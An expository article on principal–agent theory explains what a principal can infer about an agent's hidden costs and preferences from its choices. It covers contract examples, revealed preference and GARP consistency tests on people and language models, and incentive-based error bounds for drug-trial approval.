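# What a principal can learn about a self-interested agent from its costly choices

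## The principal, the agent and what stays hidden

In a principal–agent relationship, the agent chooses an action that affects the principal, who has set the terms of payment in advance. Examples include employers and employees, lenders and borrowers, insurers and policyholders, and landlords and tenants. The interests of the two differ, and the agent usually knows things that the principal does not. Economists have studied the arrangement mainly to work out what the principal should pay for, but the principal can also try to learn about the agent by watching its choices. Because the agent bears the cost of its actions, in effort, money or time, its choices carry information about what it wants and what things cost it.

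*Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, includes a car owner and a mechanic among its everyday examples of a principal and an agent. Suppose the owner brings in a car with bad brakes. The mechanic can do the job quickly, or spend an extra hour and do it thoroughly. The owner does not watch the work and could not judge it anyway. The owner can see whether the brakes hold up over the next few months, but even careful repairs sometimes fail. Requiring care in the contract would be useless because no court could check it. The owner can, however, hold back part of the bill until the brakes have lasted three months. Whether that persuades the mechanic to spend the extra hour depends on what the hour is worth to the mechanic, which only the mechanic knows.

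### The model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard version. The agent has several actions to choose from. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ. Before the agent moves, the principal announces a contract: a payment tⱼ for each outcome, never negative. The payments depend on outcomes because the principal cannot see the action. The agent's expected utility from action i is then its expected payment minus its cost,

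Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ − cᵢ,

and the agent takes the action that makes this largest. The principal keeps the expected reward minus the expected payment. If two actions tie, the convention is that the agent picks the one the principal prefers, which is fairly harmless, since a tiny extra payment would tip the balance the same way. Game theorists call this order of moves a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

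Two conditions recur in this literature. A choice is incentive-compatible if it gives the agent at least as much expected utility as any other choice open to it. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. Many papers call this constraint "individual rationality", but Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, thought that name easy to misread and preferred "participation constraint", the newer term. In the model above, the constraint holds automatically because one of the actions costs nothing and no payment is negative. In Arrow's model, the agent has other uses for its time, and the principal has to match what those would bring. For a principal that wants to learn about the agent, both conditions are inequalities that the agent's hidden costs must satisfy.

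Dütting and colleagues work through a small example with three actions and three possible rewards.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

Suppose the contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes, in that order. Action 1 earns the agent nothing. Action 2 brings an expected payment of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, which leaves 1 after its cost. Action 3 brings 8/3, which leaves 2/3 after its cost. So the agent takes action 2, and the principal expects to keep 4 − 2 = 2.

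Action 3 would create more value overall (6 − 2 = 4, against 4 − 1 = 3), but under this contract it raises the agent's expected pay by only 2/3 and its cost by 1. The principal can fix this by paying less. The middle outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so paying for it mostly rewards action 2. With payments of 0, 0 and 3, both actions leave the agent with an expected 1/2 after costs. The tie is broken in the principal's favor, so the agent takes action 3. The principal then expects to keep 3.5, and Dütting and colleagues show that no other contract does better here.

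### Hidden action and hidden information

In that example the principal never sees which action the agent took. A reward of 7 could have come from action 2 or action 3. Arrow called this hidden action and pointed out that it requires two conditions. The principal cannot observe the action, and the outcome depends partly on something else. If the outcome depended only on the action, the principal could infer the action from it. An insurer looking at a claim for a stolen car cannot tell whether the owner forgot to lock it or an expert thief got past the lock.

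But a principal that knows every number in the table does not need to see the action, because it can work out what the agent will do by doing the same arithmetic. Arrow's principal predicts the agent's action this way for any schedule of fees. Hidden action alone therefore leaves the principal nothing to learn about the agent. The principal has something to learn when there is hidden information, meaning that some of the numbers are missing because it does not know the agent's type (its private characteristics, such as its cost of effort, values or beliefs). For example, buyers of life insurance often have a better idea than the insurer of their own chances of dying young. The insurer may see that a customer bought a large policy without knowing why. Hidden action and hidden information are also called moral hazard and adverse selection, older terms from the insurance trade that Arrow thought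 fit only special cases.

Hidden types and hidden actions often occur together. A health insurer does not know how ill its customers already are and cannot observe whether they exercise. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) combines both in one model, where agents of different types can take the same action but have different odds of success.

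Papers differ widely in what they include in an agent's "type". In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026), it is the agent's cost for every action together with all its outcome probabilities. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) reduces it to a single number θ, the agent's cost per unit of effort, so an action with standard cost C costs the agent θ × C. Even this single number can change which action the agent takes. Under the same contract, which pays 0, 1 and 3, an agent with θ = 1 takes action 2, as before. An agent with θ = ½ takes action 3, which leaves it with 5/3, compared with 3/2 from action 2. An agent with θ = 3 would lose money on either action, so it does nothing.

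All this assumes an agent that knows its own costs and odds, maximizes exactly, and cares only about the average payment. Arrow's version drops the last assumption and lets the agent dislike risk, so the principal also doesn't know how strong that dislike is. Arrow also doubted how well the theory matched real contracts. He noted that sharecropping terms are remarkably uniform across farms and regions, though the theory predicts that they should vary with the weather and the soil, and that a physician's fee in practice does not depend on whether the patient recovers.

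Those complaints are mostly about the contracts that principals write. Inference from choices relies instead on the theory's assumption that the agent does what is best for itself under whatever contract it faces, and a clumsy contract does not undermine that assumption. Arrow also remarks that agents respond to rewards that appear in no contract, such as professional ethics and reputation, and this is a more serious problem for the inference. If a physician works hard to keep a good name, anyone who counts only the fees will conclude that the physician does not mind hard work.

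### Recovering, predicting, designing

A principal might study the agent's choices to recover hidden quantities, such as the cost of each action. It might only want to predict what the agent will do next. Or it might want a contract that pays off, and not care about the agent's inner workings. Success at one of these goals does not guarantee success at another, though they are easy to confuse because an agent whose type the principal knew completely would also be predictable.

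The classical method for predicting an agent's choices is revealed preference, the inference that an agent values what it chose at least as highly as what it could have chosen instead. Given a record of purchases, an economist looks for a utility function under which each purchase was the best available option. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, a 2014 paper on this problem, notes in its introduction that such a function can fit all the past data and still predict the next purchase badly.

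Design can succeed without recovery. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, give the example of a seller with one good that costs 1 per unit to make. The buyer values x units at √x, which the seller doesn't know. At price p the buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units, so the seller's profit is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²), which is highest at p = 2. The seller can find this price without knowing the buyer's valuation, by trying different prices and observing how much the buyer purchases. Roth and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the buyer's valuation and the seller's costs, a similar method works for many goods at once, with a number of trials that grows only polynomially in the number of goods.

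This shortcut leaves the principal ignorant about the agent. *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (2020) states that methods that optimize the learner's own objective don't guarantee how well they learn about the other side. A seller that has settled on a price of 2 has a good idea of how the buyer behaves near 2, but perhaps very little idea of what the buyer would do at 10.

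Many policy questions can be answered with only certain combinations of the hidden parameters, which are often much easier to determine than the individual parameters. Jacob Marschak made this observation in 1953, and Heckman (2010) revived it and named it Marschak's Maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. In the three-action example, the principal can be sure that the contract paying 0, 1 and 3 will produce action 2 without knowing the exact costs of actions 2 and 3. It is enough to know that action 2 costs no more than 2 and that the cost of action 3 exceeds the cost of action 2 by more than 2/3.

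Finding the best contract can be hard even when the principal knows every possible type and how common each one is. With a single known type, a computer can find the best contract quickly by solving one linear program per action. But Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with several possible types, even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard in general.

### What unlimited data would settle

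Suppose a second agent has the same table as the first, except that action 3 costs it 3 instead of 2. Under the contract paying 0, 1 and 3, both agents take action 2, which produces rewards of 1 and 7 half the time each. Even after repeating that contract a million times, the principal could not tell the agents apart. If it instead pays 4 for the best outcome and nothing for the others, the first agent switches to action 3, which leaves it 4/3 after its cost, compared with 1 for action 2. The second agent stays with action 2, so the principal can soon distinguish them by the proportion of 7s.

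This is the difference between an identification problem and a shortage of data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a hidden quantity identified if what one could learn from unlimited data of a given kind, together with the model, determines it uniquely. The model matters because the same records can be enough to determine the agent's costs under one set of assumptions about its behavior but not under another.

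Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term into economics in 1949, and Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, draws the practical lesson from Koopmans's definition. Statistical uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. An identification problem does not shrink, and the only ways out are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. (In the example just given, the new contract supplied the different kind of data.)

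Economists first encountered this problem when studying markets. Lewbel recounts how Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Someone studying a market from outside has to wait for such shifts, but a principal writes the contract and can change it on purpose.

Often the data narrow the hidden quantity to a set of possible values rather than a single one, which is called partial identification. The principal can still act. Manski points out that statistical decision theory, as Abraham Wald formulated it, goes from data to a decision without requiring an estimate of the true state of the world. But the principal can't be sure of picking the best action, so it needs a reasonable rule for choosing among actions when none is best in every case the data allow.

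Sample complexity, the other half of the matter, is the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. In an example from Høgsgaard's paper, a music platform wants to choose a royalty rate, which is a linear contract because it pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. The platform tests rates on a random sample of musicians and picks the one that did best. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Høgsgaard proves that a sample of about a constant times ln(1/δ)/ε² musicians is enough to come within ε of the best possible rate with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier lower bound means that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

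The large constant in the theorem gives a sample of about three million musicians for an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, though Høgsgaard made no attempt to keep it small. The scaling is more useful. Halving the error takes four times the sample, but the number of actions open to each musician makes no difference, and the platform never has to learn anyone's type. However, the pilot has to show how profitable the sampled musicians would be, on average, under any royalty rate the platform asks about, while most principals see only one choice under one contract at a time.

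Principals also tend to learn while the business is running, so a badly chosen contract costs them money. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* studies a principal who commits to a new contract each round and sees only the outcome. The usual measure is then regret, the amount the principal loses while learning compared with using the best fixed contract from the start.

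## What observed choices reveal about preferences and costs

### Each choice as a set of inequalities

The principal's task is easiest when it can see the agent's action and not just the outcome. Take the three-action example again. The principal knows the expected rewards (0, 4 and 6) and knows that action 1 costs nothing, but it does not know what actions 2 and 3 cost. It offers a linear contract that pays the agent a share α of the reward. Action i then leaves the agent with αRᵢ − cᵢ, where Rᵢ is the action's expected reward. If the agent takes action i, then for every other action k

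αRᵢ − cᵢ ≥ αRₖ − cₖ.

The principal sets the share α and knows the rewards, so only the costs are unknown. When the agent chooses among three actions, its choice gives the principal two inequalities on those costs, one for each action the agent rejected. If the principal tries three different shares, it gets six inequalities.

| Share α | Action the agent takes | What follows for the costs |
|---|---|---|
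| 0.2 | 1 | c₂ ≥ 0.8 and c₃ ≥ 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | c₂ ≤ 1.2 and c₃ − c₂ ≥ 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | c₃ − c₂ ≤ 1.2 and c₃ ≤ 3.6 |

The agent turned down action 2 at a share of 0.2, where it would have paid 0.8, and took it at a share of 0.3, where it paid 1.2, so action 2 costs the agent between 0.8 and 1.2. Action 3 has an expected reward 2 higher than action 2, which is worth an extra 0.6 to the agent at a share of 0.3 and an extra 1.2 at a share of 0.6. The agent turned down the extra 0.6 and accepted the extra 1.2, so action 3 costs between 0.6 and 1.2 more than action 2.

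The principal can narrow these ranges by trying shares in between. A trial at 0.25 cuts the range for action 2 in half, and six halvings shrink it from 0.4 to less than 0.01. Each trial brings the principal closer to the share at which the agent switches actions. Dütting and colleagues draw the agent's payoff from each action as a straight line in α. The agent always takes the action whose line is highest, so it switches where two lines cross. In the example, it switches from action 1 to action 2 at a share of 1/4, where 4 × 1/4 = c₂, so action 2 costs exactly 1. It switches to action 3 at a share of 1/2, where the extra pay of 2 × 1/2 equals the extra cost, so action 3 costs exactly 2.

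The principal cannot learn some costs exactly, however many contracts it tries. Suppose a fourth action costs 1.8 and brings a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and of 7 with probability 2/3. Those odds are an even mix of the odds for actions 2 and 3, whose costs average 1.5. Under any contract, the fourth action's expected pay is therefore the average of theirs, but it costs 0.3 more than their average, so at least one of them is better for the agent, and the agent never takes the fourth. The principal can infer only that the fourth action costs at least 1.5, because the agent would behave the same way if it cost 180. Dütting and colleagues give the general rule that no contract can induce an action if some mixture of the others produces the same odds at a lower average cost.

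The free action also lets the principal learn the actual cost of each action. Only the differences between costs affect which action an agent picks from a fixed list, so an agent with costs of 5, 6 and 7 makes the same choices as one with costs of 0, 1 and 2. Because action 1 costs nothing, the difference between the costs of actions 1 and 2 is the cost of action 2. If the principal did not know what action 1 cost, or if the agent had no way to stay out, the principal could still infer from the switching points that each action costs 1 more than the one before, but not what each action costs. The principal needs to know the actual costs once the agent can leave, because they determine how much it must pay to keep the agent.

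### Choices from budgets

Economists developed most of the theory of inference from choice with shoppers rather than employees in mind. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to base the theory of demand on observed purchases, without first assuming a utility function that nobody can measure. The price of a basket the shopper could have bought but didn't corresponds to the forgone pay in the contract example.

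Single purchases reveal little, but several together can contradict each other. Here a shopper buys apples and bread on two days at different prices.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Amount spent | What the other day's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 10 | 9 |

On day 1, the shopper could have bought the day-2 basket and had 4 left over. On day 2, the shopper could have bought the day-1 basket and had 1 left over. No one who prefers more apples and more bread, and whose tastes stay the same, would make both choices.

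The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases of any length. Suppose the shopper bought A when B was affordable, and bought B when C was affordable. Then GARP requires that the shopper never bought C when A cost strictly less than C.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing this test is all that utility maximization requires of a finite set of purchases. If the purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function exists for which every purchase was the best affordable one, and if they violate GARP, none does (setting aside trivial functions that are indifferent to everything). The theorem also supplies a way to find the function. Write xₜ for the basket bought on day t and pₜ for that day's prices. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every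 pair of days s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on day t, λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper that day, and pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the other basket would have cost. So the other basket can be better by at most what the extra money was worth, and if it was cheaper, it has to be worse. For the purchases in the table, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −4λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂, so each basket would have to be worse than the other.

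Now suppose the shopper had bought 6 apples and 2 loaves on day 2, again for 10. That basket would have cost 14 on day 1, so the two days' choices no longer conflict. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ 2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. If both λs equal 1, any value of u₂ − u₁ from 1 to 2 satisfies them. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that many different utility functions usually fit the same finite data. The contract example gave exact costs because the agent was trading effort for money at a known rate and the principal could find the switching points. A handful of purchases gives little more than a ranking of some baskets. Nor can a finite set of purchases show that the shopper's tastes lack steadily diminishing returns, because if any reasonable utility function fits the purchases, so does one with that property.

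People rarely satisfy GARP perfectly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which shrinks every budget by the same factor e. A purchase then counts as evidence that the agent preferred the chosen basket to another only if the other basket cost no more than e times what the agent spent. The index is the value of e below which the contradictions disappear. In the table, the day-1 basket cost 9 on day 2, when the shopper spent 10. Once e drops below 0.9, that comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.9. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

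When a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one, the index can equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP. Andrews shows that an experimenter can avoid this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and bases each choice only on that choice's prices and income. Another option is a money pump index, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as the amount a trader could extract from the inconsistency. In the example, a trader could buy both baskets for 17 in total, each on the day it was cheaper, and sell them to the shopper for 22 in total, each at the prices of the day the shopper chose it. The profit of 5 is about 23 percent of the shopper's spending.

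### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, and the exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer picked one decision and, with equal probability, one of its two accounts. The person received €0.25 for every point in that account.

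The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average before the contradictions disappeared. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones. Choi and colleagues also found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after they controlled for income, education and occupation. They concluded that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions.

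Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt that consistency is a general trait. They had two years of supermarket records for 1,055 regular shoppers in southern China, and they had the same people make 22 decisions about risk in a similar task. The average consistency index was almost identical in the two settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 for monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. But the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero, and using three other indices made no difference. Even within the supermarket, scores for different kinds of food or different years were only weakly related. In a second experiment with 302 people, scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were somewhat correlated, at between 0.25 and 0.41.

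Both findings can be true. Perhaps dividing money between risky accounts has more in common with managing savings than with buying vegetables. But a principal that finds an agent consistent on a test can't assume that the agent is equally consistent at work, where the principal would have to draw inferences from its choices.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. If prices never change and only the shopper's income does, the budget lines never cross, and a shopper who spends everything can't violate GARP, whatever they buy. Researchers check a test's power by running it on simulated agents that choose at random. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, only 1.5 percent of random agents scored above 0.9, so the human average of 0.941 shows that people chose more consistently than they would have at random.

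The supermarket data look weaker on a stricter test. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across that person's unchanged budgets, then checked whether the real choices scored higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. At the 5 percent level, 77 percent of people passed in the risk experiment but only 23 percent passed in the supermarket, a difference that did not appear in the average index. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from seasons, discounts and changing tastes, which the test cannot distinguish from mistakes.

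Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that with only two goods, every violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two purchases. A test with two accounts therefore can't catch an agent whose choices are consistent in every pair but form a cycle across three or more choices.

Even a powerful test shows only that the agent is maximizing something. Choi and colleagues point out that a person who puts every point into the first account, whatever the rates, gets a perfect score of 1, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. Yet the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first is more expensive, putting everything into the second would give the same chance of a larger payment. To catch this error, they combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, then tested the combined set. The average score fell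 from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 of the 1,182 people almost always put everything into the same account, so most of the drop came from less extreme versions of the same error.

A consistent agent may also be following a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices fit a utility function were often using simple rules that imitate one. Choi and colleagues note that complexity can push people toward such rules, so their choices may not reveal their actual preferences. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports no GARP violations in worms' average choices on seven budget lines, which varied the "prices" of two foods. A test with seven budgets and two foods is easy to pass, but the result is still a reason not to infer deliberation from consistent choices.

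### Sen's and Hausman's objections

In a series of papers that began in 1973, Amartya Sen criticized inferring people's preferences from their choices. He argued that people sometimes act from duty or commitment, against what they would like best. He also argued that we can't call a pattern of choices consistent or inconsistent without some idea of what the chooser is trying to do. In his best-known example, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. Choosing nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing looks contradictory unless we know that the guest doesn't want to take the last one.

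The chooser's condition can also change between choices. *Vaccine Refusal* repeats an example from Alex Kacelnik, who studies animal behavior, in which a diner prefers lamb to ice cream at eight o'clock, ice cream to coffee at nine, and coffee to lamb at half past nine. The choices are circular, but nobody would call the diner irrational.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman's main objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed, because people choose according to what they think their options are. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he prefers death to a life with her.

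The same thing can happen to the principal in the contract example. Suppose the agent thinks the expected rewards of actions 2 and 3 are 3 and 5, when they are actually 4 and 6. Its costs are still 1 and 2. It switches to action 2 at a share of 1/3 instead of 1/4, and to action 3 at 1/2, as before. A principal that assumes the agent knows the true rewards will calculate costs of 4/3 and 7/3. Both figures are too high, and trying other shares will not correct them.

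Many economists reply that they never meant utility to describe what goes on in anyone's head. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* adopts this view from the game theorist Ken Binmore and notes that it needs no account of the psychological processes behind a decision. On Binmore's reading, the economist assigns an option more utility because the agent chooses it, so the utility isn't the reason for the choice. The principal's figures of 4/3 and 7/3 are then a good summary of how the agent responds to different shares, and they correctly predict its choice at every share.

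That answers Hausman only while the agent's beliefs stay the same. If the principal shows the agent last year's results, and the agent realizes what the actions really bring in, it will start taking action 2 at a share of 1/4. A principal relying on the old figures will not expect that. So the economists' reply is good enough if the principal only wants to adjust the share, but not if it plans to train the agent or give it new information.

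Economists answer Sen differently, by describing the options more carefully. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, and once the description reflects this, the choices no longer contradict each other. But anyone who can redescribe the options after seeing the choices can make any set of choices consistent. The test is therefore informative only if the principal decides beforehand what counts as the same option, which requires knowing something about the agent's reasons.

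### Tests on language models

In the last few years, researchers have given the same kinds of tests to large language models. Unlike human subjects, a model doesn't bear the cost of its choices, and any payment mentioned in its instructions is hypothetical. The tests therefore measure whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence about preferences than a choice that costs the agent something.

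An early study, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, found that GPT-3.5's decisions about risk, time, sharing and food were more consistent than people's. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5's average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, but notes that the tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, examined how much such results depend on how the questions are asked. They gave four models 25 budget decisions about risk and another 25 about sharing with a stranger, and ran each set 100 times. In the standard version, a model answered one question at a time with its earlier answers in view, and could choose any division of 100 points. One variation put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and another limited the model to a list of 21 divisions.

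| Model | Risk: standard | Risk: single prompt | Risk: list | Sharing: standard | Sharing: single prompt | Sharing: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

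The two larger models scored close to 1 in every version of the question Wang and colleagues used. The two small ones did about as well as people in the standard version and often much worse in the others. All four models are now old, and the gap between them suggests the format matters less as models improve.

But the models' choices varied more across prompts than their consistency did. Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of a particular sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of these personas significantly affected the consistency index, but in games about sharing, cooperation and risk, they significantly changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of the comparisons. Having to pick from a list did so in 55 percent. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent under each prompt and still reveal different preferences under different prompts, so the preferences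 a principal infers depend on both the model and the prompt.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 took very different risks in a simulated gambling task depending on whether its prompt described a poor or a wealthy person. The average risk scores differed by about four standard deviations. The pattern matched what prospect theory, a standard psychological account of risky choice, predicts for people. It also matched popular stereotypes of rich and poor people, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

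Personas may affect consistency too. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which models complied substantially less with GARP when assigned specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist. That conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result, and the difference may come from the roles or the tasks. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, since there is no obvious reason for a model to make the same choices when playing two different people.

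Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investment choices. Each model saw portfolios labeled A and B, with an expected return and a measure of risk for each, and answered with a single letter. After correcting for a tendency to favor one label, Buchanan and Foster found that every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. Eleven of the twelve also ranked sets of three portfolios without circular preferences at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 percent of the time.

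Irrelevant details still affected the answers. When A and B were the same portfolio, several models picked the same letter nearly every time. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but the same habit could decide a choice between two that are almost equally good. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both also changed how strongly the models favored one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means the odds between the original two did not change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B. Sen's dinner guest also responds to an extra option, but the guest has a reason to, while there is no obvious reason for a bad third investment to change the comparison between two better ones. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, which shows when two options are close.

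A model that must answer with a single letter has no room to think, and Buchanan and Foster deliberately excluded models that reason before answering. Reasoning seems to help models choose rationally. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that reasoned longer committed substantially fewer.

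Results also depend on what the questions are about. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for an item. Their examples covered flights, apartments and hotels. They found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This test is harder than GARP because the numbers must be consistent, not just the rankings. It also tests how well a model represents someone else's preferences, so a model could fail it and still choose consistently for itself.

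A model may answer the same moral question differently each time it is asked. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that this variation is not irrational in itself, in models or in people. But the researcher then has to decide how often an agent must pick one option over another before the choices count as a preference. If an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 55 percent of the time, a researcher who accepts any majority will find circular preferences, while one who requires 60 percent will find none.

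## What the decision to pay for a test reveals

A drug company's decision whether to run a clinical trial is a single yes-or-no choice, unlike the long record left by a shopper who buys at many different prices. The decision can still be informative, because a large trial costs tens of millions of dollars and a company that expects its drug to fail would rather keep the money. A regulator that takes this into account can draw a stronger conclusion from the trial than the result alone would support.

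### From the choice to the bound

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) work out how much stronger in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*. The principal in their model is a regulator that wants to approve products that work and reject those that don't. The agent is a company with a private belief about its own product, perhaps based on early laboratory results. The regulator announces a threshold τ, and the company then either stays out at no cost or pays C for a trial. The trial yields a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the product did nothing. If the p-value is τ or lower, the regulator approves the product and the company earns R. An ineffective product passes with probability at most τ, by the definition of a p-value. Both sides know C and R, and the company cannot influence the result, so only its belief is hidden.

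Suppose the company runs the trial. It must expect at least to break even, so R × P(approval) − C ≥ 0. By its own reckoning, then,

P(approval) ≥ C/R.

The chance that the product is ineffective and still wins approval is at most τ. Dividing this by the chance of approval gives

P(ineffective | approval) = P(ineffective and approval) / P(approval) ≤ τ / (C/R) = τR/C.

If approval is worth 100 times the cost of the trial, a company that pays for the trial must believe it has at least a 1 percent chance of approval. If τ, the chance that an ineffective product passes the trial, is 0.0025, then at most 0.25 percentage points of the company's chance can come from the possibility that its product is ineffective. So the chance that an approved product is ineffective is at most 25 percent. A regulator that wants to keep this chance to at most α can set τ = αC/R, where C is the cost of the trial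 and R is the value of approval, without estimating for itself how likely the product is to work.

The regulator learns little from the decision to enter by itself. In this example, it shows only that the company thinks its product has at least about a 0.75 percent chance of working (the minimum is higher if the trial often misses products that work). The regulator learns the rest from the trial result, because a working product can be up to 400 times as likely to pass as a useless one. But the regulator still needs the 0.75 percent minimum, because without it nearly every product in trials might be useless, and then nearly every product that passed would be useless too.

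The actual share of mistakes among approvals can be far below the bound. Bates and colleagues simulated a population in which 1 percent of agents are promising, with an 80 percent chance that their product works, and the rest know that theirs does not. A trial costs 1, approval is worth 100, and a working product shifts the test statistic by one standard error. Promising agents start running trials when τ reaches about 0.0005. At τ = 0.0025, where the bound is 25 percent, only promising agents take part and about 2 percent of approvals are mistakes. Just below τ = 0.01, the share is still about 3 percent, although the bound is close to 100 percent. At 0.01, unpromising agents also start running trials, and the share jumps to 93 percent.

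The bound is loose in between because it must hold even for the least confident agent that would still pay for a trial. The regulator cannot tell from an agent's entry whether the agent is nearly certain of success or just hopeful enough to pay.

### Agents with wrong beliefs

These probabilities come from the agent's own belief, which may be mistaken. An overconfident company will pay for trials that a better-informed one would skip. Bates and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the result that doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs. If any group of agents with the same C and R ran trials, and the group as a whole at least breaks even in expectation, then ineffective products make up at most a share τR/C of its expected approvals.

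If 1,000 agents spend 1 each, they need at least 10 approvals worth 100 each to get their money back. Even if all 1,000 products were useless, a threshold of 0.0025 would let through only 2.5 of them on average. If half the approvals were mistakes, there could be no more than 5 approvals, and the group would lose at least half of what it spent. Losses like that would be hard to miss over many trials, so the regulator can roughly check the assumption by looking at whether the industry makes money.

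The guarantee covers the group as a whole but not each part of it. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were deluded startups with useless products, every approval they won would be a mistake, even if the other 800 kept the group solvent. Similarly, an industry's profits on a few best-selling drugs could cover its losses on a class of minor drugs where most approvals are mistakes.

### US drug approval

Bates and colleagues apply the bound to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has traditionally asked for two successful trials, usually at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Half of that covers results in the wrong direction, so a placebo passes one trial with probability 0.025 and both with probability 0.000625. The agency has also accepted single trials with stronger results, which Bates and colleagues model as a 0.005 probability that a placebo passes.

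Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, add a much looser rule, under which a drug needs to succeed in only one of two trials. The FDA is usually stricter, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one insignificant one. The figures below assume total trial costs of $50 million.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit if approved | Average gain from testing a placebo | Bound on the share of approved drugs that are ineffective |
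|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials | 0.0625% | $1 billion | −$49 million | 1.25% |
| Two trials | 0.0625% | $10 billion | −$44 million | 12.5% |
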